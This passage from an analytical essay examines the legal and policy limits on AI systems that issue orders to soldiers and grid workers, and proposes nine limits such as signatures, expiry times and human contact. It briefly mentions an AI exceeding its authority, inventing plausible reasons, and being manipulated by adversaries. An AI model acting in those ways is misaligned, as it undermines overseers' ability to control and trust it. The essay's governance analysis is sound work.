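That regulation protects workers who would otherwise put themselves in danger, but in the switch case the danger is to someone else. The line worker can rely instead on the federal rule against re-energising a line before everyone is clear, and the law protects him from retaliation for reporting a hazard. British law is simpler here because it protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent.

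### Liability for obeying and for refusing

The table shows how American law applies to the two cases, assuming that the captain validly authorised the system and that the line worker told the control room about his colleague.

| What happens | Person who receives the order | Superior or employer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platoon crosses and loses soldiers, but the building was safe | Probably no offence | The captain may be derelict if she used the system negligently | Possible claim, but a strong defence |
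| The platoon stays and the artillery hits it | The platoon leader may face charges of disobedience and dereliction | Little liability for the order itself | Little liability |
| The platoon stays and no artillery comes | The platoon leader may still face a disobedience charge | Questions about the false warning | Possible contract dispute |
| The worker closes the switch and kills his colleague | Possible prosecution | Safety penalties and compensation, and the system operator may lose her job | Possible claim from the family |
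| The worker refuses and his colleague was there | Protected for reporting the hazard | Possible penalties for the unsafe order | Possible contract dispute |
| The worker refuses and the line was clear | Possible discipline, which he could contest | Usually little liability for a longer power cut | Little liability |

If the platoon leader keeps everyone inside, she is the one likely to face charges, because her soldiers are obeying her. The fact that the artillery never arrives does not make the order unlawful. Her best defences would be that the captain's instruction to follow the system was too general, or that she honestly doubted the message was genuine. The army might also decide not to prosecute an officer whose disobedience had saved her platoon.

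If the captain obeys the AI's order and soldiers die needlessly, their families have little legal recourse. Sending one's own troops into danger is not normally a war crime. American service members and their families generally cannot sue the government for injuries arising from military service, although they may receive benefits. Military suppliers also have a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The captain could face up to 18 months' confinement for a negligent dereliction that caused death, but a prosecutor would have to show that a reasonably careful officer would not have relied on the system.

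The line worker's incentives are almost the reverse. If he obeys, his warning to the control room becomes evidence that he knew the risk. If he refuses, he may lose some pay or have to fight a reprimand, but he is unlikely to be prosecuted. The utility could remove that smaller penalty by promising not to discipline anyone who honestly refuses an order on safety grounds. An army could make a similar promise for some of an AI's orders, but it would have to decide which ones before sending the platoon into the town.

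## Current rules and the limits they place on AI orders

No rule in force in the United States, Australia or the European Union appears to impose a general ban on AI systems giving orders to people. Most military rules concern machines that use force themselves. Grid regulation and labour law are more relevant because they already deal with how people receive instructions at work. An army could promise not to punish soldiers who refuse certain AI orders, but current law offers little guidance on which orders those should be.

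### American military rules

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive addresses machines that use force rather than machines that give orders. It would apply to an AI that told a gunner to fire only if the AI counted as part of a weapon system, and it would not apply to an AI that told a platoon to cross a street.

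*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, the directive might also cover software that directs the people who carry out steps in the chain. It still would not cover the order to the platoon to leave a building, because leaving is not a step towards attacking anyone.

In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, had asked for a review only every two or three years. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have come out by the start of December, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

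The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. An AI is not an individual in the ordinary sense, so this definition seems to exclude an AI general with authority of its own. It probably allows the bounded arrangement, in which the captain belongs to the chain and the system sends out orders under her authority. However, a soldier could not use the definition to defend a refusal in court, because the memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights.

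Two other passages in the memorandum limit AI orders less than they seem to. One keeps commanders accountable "at every level of command", but it concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not every order a system might issue. The other requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The definition has no time limit, so a system could meet it even if the correction came after a platoon had carried out the system's order.

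A third, more useful passage requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This reduces the danger that a supplier's update will quietly change how much risk to troops the system allows. But an official in Washington could approve an update that the captain never hears about.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft Senate defence bill that would turn the human-judgement requirement into law. Weapons would need a way for people to intervene or take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and study whether using AI weakens essential military skills. The draft's rules on autonomy concern force, so they would not cover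 an order to move. The bill's prospects were uncertain when Liang wrote, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

It is also unclear how firmly the department still holds to the existing requirement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently removed" it. Months later, Liang still treated the requirement as part of Directive 3000.09. A memo can change officials' priorities without repealing a directive, but it may leave them unsure which to follow.

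American law on nuclear weapons comes closer to addressing AI command, because a launch depends on crews who obey an order. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. A missile crew that launched on an AI's order would not be carrying out a presidential decision, even though people had turned the keys. But the passage is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

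The Senate draft would go further and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand sought to ban. A President with a few minutes to decide could therefore receive AI advice that was hard to reject.

### International commitments and Australia's policy

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. The more than 50 countries that have endorsed it agree to use AI within a responsible human chain of command and control, train people to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. These commitments would cover software that directs soldiers, but they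 leave open whether such software may give orders.

Since 2023 the United Nations General Assembly has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons, which concern machines using force. In December 2024 it adopted a separate resolution on other military uses of AI. That resolution is broad enough to include command software, but it too has no specific rule on orders to people. These resolutions do not bind states either.

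Australia's Defence AI Policy of March 2026 requires that uses of AI be lawful, follow the department's values and have controls in proportion to the risk. These requirements presumably apply to an AI that gives soldiers orders, but the policy doesn't specifically address such orders, at least in the account on The Cove. The account's author argues that without an Australian operational standard, commanders in practice follow whatever standard an ally has built into its software.

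The American phrase covers judgement over the use of force, while Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" are not limited to force. This difference matters for orders because a British officer could have a duty to oversee a system that only moves trucks, while Directive 3000.09 would not require this of an American officer.

The Cove also offers draft procedures for strikes that an AI recommends. Before a commander authorises a strike, an operator would read out the recommendation, the system's confidence, the model's identity and a warning about any doubtful data, and the commander would repeat each item. Riskier strikes would need a second approver, and the unit would keep a record for review. These procedures cover advice to a commander, but parts could be adapted to orders that a system sends to soldiers.

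### Meaningful human command

For more than a decade, many diplomats and campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, list four elements that definitions of it tend to share:

- Operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions.
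- They can intervene effectively, with enough time to understand what is happening.
- Designers have tested the system and made it predictable.
- A framework of accountability covers the system from design to retirement.

Hepworth and colleagues think this model is poorly suited to war because constant supervision gives up much of the speed that made autonomy attractive, and it fails when the enemy jams the radio link. They propose that people exercise command instead. A commander would state a mission's purpose, method and desired result, and the machine would act on its own within that intent, like a subordinate under mission command.

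Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command", used it more narrowly, to mean that the commander authorises a set of well-defined actions in advance. The difference matters when the machine directs people. If the commander's intent is to hold a town until dusk, almost any order to a soldier could serve it, including one to stay in a building under heavy fire. A list of authorised actions would at least show which orders nobody had agreed to. Hepworth and colleagues themselves warn that complex settings make a machine more likely to misinterpret its commander or exceed acceptable bounds.

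Both versions mainly describe the person in charge of the machine. A captain can have complete authority over a system while the system has none over her soldiers, so meaningful human command doesn't by itself oblige soldiers to obey the machine. Hepworth and colleagues accept, much as Wilcox and Metcalf do, that a machine cannot return a commander's trust. They also cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed robots than in teams where machines directed people. An army that adopted machine-directed teams might therefore have trouble finding willing soldiers, whatever its rules.

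### Civilian rules on instructions from software

On the North American power grid, only a person can issue an Operating Instruction. This NERC rule predates current AI and is one of the clearest restrictions on machine orders. When two people speak directly, another NERC standard requires the recipient to repeat the instruction and the issuer to confirm or correct it. This takes several seconds and catches many misheard line numbers, but it may not catch an error if both people are relying on the same faulty record.

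In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They advised operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to have a safe way to keep running if the AI fails. They also warned against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary and mostly about machines that operate equipment. Still, ordering someone to make a power line live is a safety decision, so a utility that followed the advice would not let a language model give that order.

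The US Department of Homeland Security has a binding internal rule that comes close to addressing AI command. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department may not rely solely on an AI's output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denials of benefits, so an officer could not arrest someone on an AI's instruction alone. Under a revision that took effect in September 2026, human oversight is mandatory when an AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including effects on critical infrastructure. The rule covers only AI used by the department or on its behalf, so it would not protect a line worker who takes orders from a private utility's own AI.

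Labour law deals more directly with software that gives people instructions. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, whose app may tell them where to go and how much they will earn. The directive does not ban these instructions, but it requires platforms to have trained staff who can override automated decisions, and it protects those staff from dismissal for doing so. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask a human contact to explain a decision, and the platform must give written reasons for certain serious decisions. Platforms may not use their systems to put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

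Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A rider's claims depend on that law, and governments often miss such deadlines. The directive does not cover soldiers, and it covers a utility's line workers only if they find their work through a platform.

The EU AI Act applies more broadly to ordinary workplaces but excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its high-risk category includes AI that makes decisions about promotion or dismissal, monitors performance, or allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. Software that sends the nearest crew to a fault might fall outside this part of the definition. The category also includes safety components used to supply electricity, gas and water, which may cover a system that controls switching.

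For high-risk systems, the employer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must be able to disregard the system's output or stop the system. The Act also mentions automation bias. The employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them. These duties give power to a supervisor rather than to the person who receives the instruction. People affected by a high-risk system's decisions can generally ask for an explanation, but the Act excludes critical infrastructure systems from that right, so a worker in the switch case might not have it.

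None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that lawmakers had postponed them. They will now apply to worker management and critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws from 2 August 2028.

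California's 2026 law on AI firing decisions addresses dismissal more than the instructions software gives workers. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject in October 2025. A rule about dismissal does not restrict what software may tell a warehouse worker to do next, but it can make refusal easier, because an instruction is less like an order when the software that gave it cannot also get the worker fired.

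### Nine possible limits on AI orders

An organisation that wants an AI to issue orders could combine parts of these rules and proposals with the lessons of earlier failures. Two more American sources are useful for setting an expiry time, although neither concerns AI orders. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, summarises a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver of Directive 3000.09, including the reason and expected duration. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that allows time-limited approvals for counter-drone equipment.

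In the table, "inference" marks a step beyond what the rules or proposals themselves contain.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Source | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person grants the authority | Nobody answers for the order | The Cove; NSPM-11's chain of individuals | None per order |
| A closed list of order types | The system orders something nobody foresaw | Devitt's authorised actions; inference for orders to people | None for listed orders, but others must wait for a person |
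| An expiry time | Authority outlasts the situation or the person behind it | Inference from time limits on waivers and approvals | A short pause at each renewal |
| Proof of origin | Someone forges or alters an order | The Cove's model and data labels; inference for digital signatures | Under a second if automatic |
| A stated reason | The recipient cannot recognise a mistake | Platform Work Directive; inference for urgent orders | A few seconds to read |
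| Refusal without penalty | People obey orders they believe are wrong | Safety law for workers; inference for soldiers | None if people obey, but a good order may go undone |
| A human who can be reached in time | A doubt reaches nobody with power to act | Annett and Giordano; EU oversight duties | Seconds to minutes when someone asks |
| A complete record | Investigators cannot find the cause | Senate draft; Annett and Giordano | Almost none |
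| Independent testing | One fault reaches everyone at once | Senate draft | Weeks or months before use and after updates |

A signature proves that an order came from the system but not that the system had the authority to give it, so the recipient's radio would also have to check the list and the expiry time. Software could do this while verifying the signature. The check has to run separately from the AI because a system that exceeds its authority may also misjudge that authority.

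A closed list of the orders an AI may give needs conditions as well as types of order. "Close a switch" is too broad, because it could energize a line that a crew is still working on. Allowing the order only after every crew has released its clearance prevents this, provided that the releases are genuine. Too many conditions would make the list unusable in a battle. An army might let an AI order troops to move, halt, take cover and deliver supplies, but allow only people to give orders to fire.

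The reason stated for an order should include something the recipient can check. A platoon leader can read "Artillery expected within 60 seconds" on the move and might look for a cellar, whereas "Risk score 0.94" would give her almost no information. A persuasive system could also invent a plausible reason, so the record should include the data behind the order as well as the message.

The human contact needs authority and, preferably, information that the system did not supply. Annett and Giordano want field supervisors to stay in real-time contact with military AI and be able to override it. They also want the system to signal its own anomalies early enough for someone to respond before harm occurs. They concede that human judgement causes some delay, but argue that people can judge more accurately with the extra time. Their argument is plausible for deciding whether a building is a school,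 but much less so for responding to shells already in the air.

Requiring a reachable human also conflicts with one argument for meaningful human command, that delegating authority to machines lets them keep working when communications fail. If an army required contact, an enemy could stop every AI order by jamming the radio, but without that requirement the system would have the most freedom when nobody could correct it. As a compromise, the army could permit fewer kinds of orders after contact is lost, so that the system could still order soldiers to take cover but not to advance. That rule is an inference, and an army would have to test whether soldiers remembered it under fire.

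Testing is the most burdensome limit if the software changes often. Suppose an independent laboratory needs six weeks to test a version and the supplier releases a new one every four weeks. A newer version will be available before the laboratory approves the last one, so the army must either use the older version or send out orders from software that nobody independent has tested. The Cove recommends that Australia consider a fresh legal review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces a model. An organisation could save time by testing small changes less thoroughly, but it would need some evidence that a change was small.

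### Applying the limits to the switch and the platoon

Suppose a manager at the grid company has given the control system authority until midnight to order switches closed. The list permits the order only after all crews have released their clearances. If the releases are genuine, the signature is valid and the worker has no objection, the limits permit the order.

If the worker reports that his colleague is still on the line, the rules forbid the system from repeating the order until somebody has checked. If the system gives its reason as "clearance released at 14:10", the worker could radio his colleague or find out that someone had released a different crew's clearance. A controller who could only read him the same database would not count as a human with the power to resolve the doubt.

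The limits would also permit a fatal order if the release was false and the worker did not notice. Stricter conditions would help. For example, the system could require confirmation from the device of the person entitled to release the clearance. This might take a minute, a delay that would matter little in most power cuts.

The nine limits don't resolve one version of the switch case, in which the colleague does not respond, nobody can see him, and a hospital's batteries will run out in ten minutes. The limits require the company to investigate but don't specify how long it should wait. Existing law is stricter here, because the federal rule on clearances requires the line to stay dead until everyone is clear.

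Almost all of the limits on orders to the platoon have to take effect before the order arrives. A colonel might authorise the system to order units out of buildings in one town until dawn, after independent testers had measured its errors in similar towns. The system could not then give the same order in a different town, after dawn or without a valid signature. It also could not order the platoon to fire from the window if firing was not on the list of authorised orders.

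Suppose the soldiers need 5 seconds to read the order and 35 to get out and cross the open ground. That leaves 20 seconds for a question. An officer who answered at once could confirm that the order was genuine and that the system had detected artillery, but she could not review the order fully. If 40 platoons called her in the same minute, most would get no answer, so the army could not honestly say that soldiers can reach a human in time to question an order like this. It would have to leave such orders off the list or accept an exception in advance.

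The limits do not establish whether leaving the building is safer, or clearly settle whether a soldier may refuse the order to leave. An army could protect a soldier who refuses because of something the system probably could not see, such as the hand-painted mine warning, but not one who refuses only because crossing is dangerous. The soldier would have to report what he saw when he could, but would not have to prove it under fire.

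Under the limits, the system may not use an order without a valid signature to command the platoon, but the artillery fire it warns of may be real. The radio should therefore display the message as an unverified warning instead of deleting it. The platoon leader could then still decide to run, and nobody could punish her for staying.

### Whether competition would erode the limits

It is hard for an army to keep a rule that slows it down when its rival has no such rule. Suppose two armies both require a person to check urgent orders. Either could gain by dropping the check while the other kept it. If both dropped it, neither would have an advantage and both would carry out more mistaken orders. A treaty could help only if each side could verify the other's compliance, and the satellite images used to count missile silos can't show whether an officer read an order before it went out.

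Some recent American policy fits this prediction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new command for autonomous weapons in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to start operating by October 2027. According to their memo, the secretary can delegate whatever authorities he already has if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The command is meant to supply unmanned systems, not to put software in charge of soldiers, but the same pressure for speed would affect rules on AI orders.

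The counter-drone memo shifts the burden of justification to anyone who rejects a request, who must sign an explanation. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. This is reasonable when drones are attacking a base. If the same approach were applied to AI orders, an officer who stopped an order would have to justify her decision, while one who let it through would not.

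Limits can also weaken without any change to their text if nobody has the time or staff to apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office asked officials from 10 military AI projects about the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. The survey does not show that the Pentagon has abandoned the guidelines, since most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow them and some were at an early stage. The sample was also small, covering 10 of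 more than 300 projects.

Independent testing faces a similar problem. The Senate draft gives new duties to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but Liang reports that the department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If the office has too few testers, it will have to test fewer systems or test them less thoroughly, even if the law requires tests against realistic enemies.

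The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can also now waive any requirement of its AI directive, including the prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must document the reasons. Tom Bowman, a policy lawyer quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, objects that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. Some waivers are sensible, since no list can anticipate every emergency. But if one official can grant them indefinitely, the limits depend on that official's discretion.

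Suppliers' limits are not secure either. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its AI in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reports that Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and the dispute went to federal court. Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. Elected governments have a fair claim to decide such questions, but limits on AI orders would then depend on the government's own rules, and a supplier's contract would be a poor substitute for those.

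Commentators disagree about whether the recent policy is a retreat. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from governance first to adoption first, while Klare sees it as more cautious than the administration's earlier policy, partly because it requires rigorous testing. The memorandum supports both readings, since it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for reliable, controllable systems. The Senate committee's Republican majority accepted rules that Democrats had largely written, which is some evidence against a retreat.

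Caution can serve military interests too. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire and warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. An army that drops signature checks gives its enemy a way to command its troops. If it keeps no records, it will probably repeat its mistakes.

The pressure should therefore be stronger on some of the nine limits than on others. A named authority, a closed list, an expiry time, signatures and records add almost no work to each order, so an army gains little by abandoning them. Human contact and independent testing should face much more pressure, because human contact can delay orders during a battle and independent testing can delay new software by months. The closed list could also grow as commanders add useful types of orders one at a time. Congress or a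 parliament could require notice of each addition, as in the provision on waivers, and have the addition expire unless a named officer renewed it.

Electric utilities are under less pressure of this kind. Many are regional monopolies, so they don't risk losing to a rival that restores power faster. They still have reasons to cut corners, since regulators measure outages and control-room staff cost money. But one regulator can impose the same clearance rule on every company in its territory and inspect their records, which no authority can do for two armies at war.
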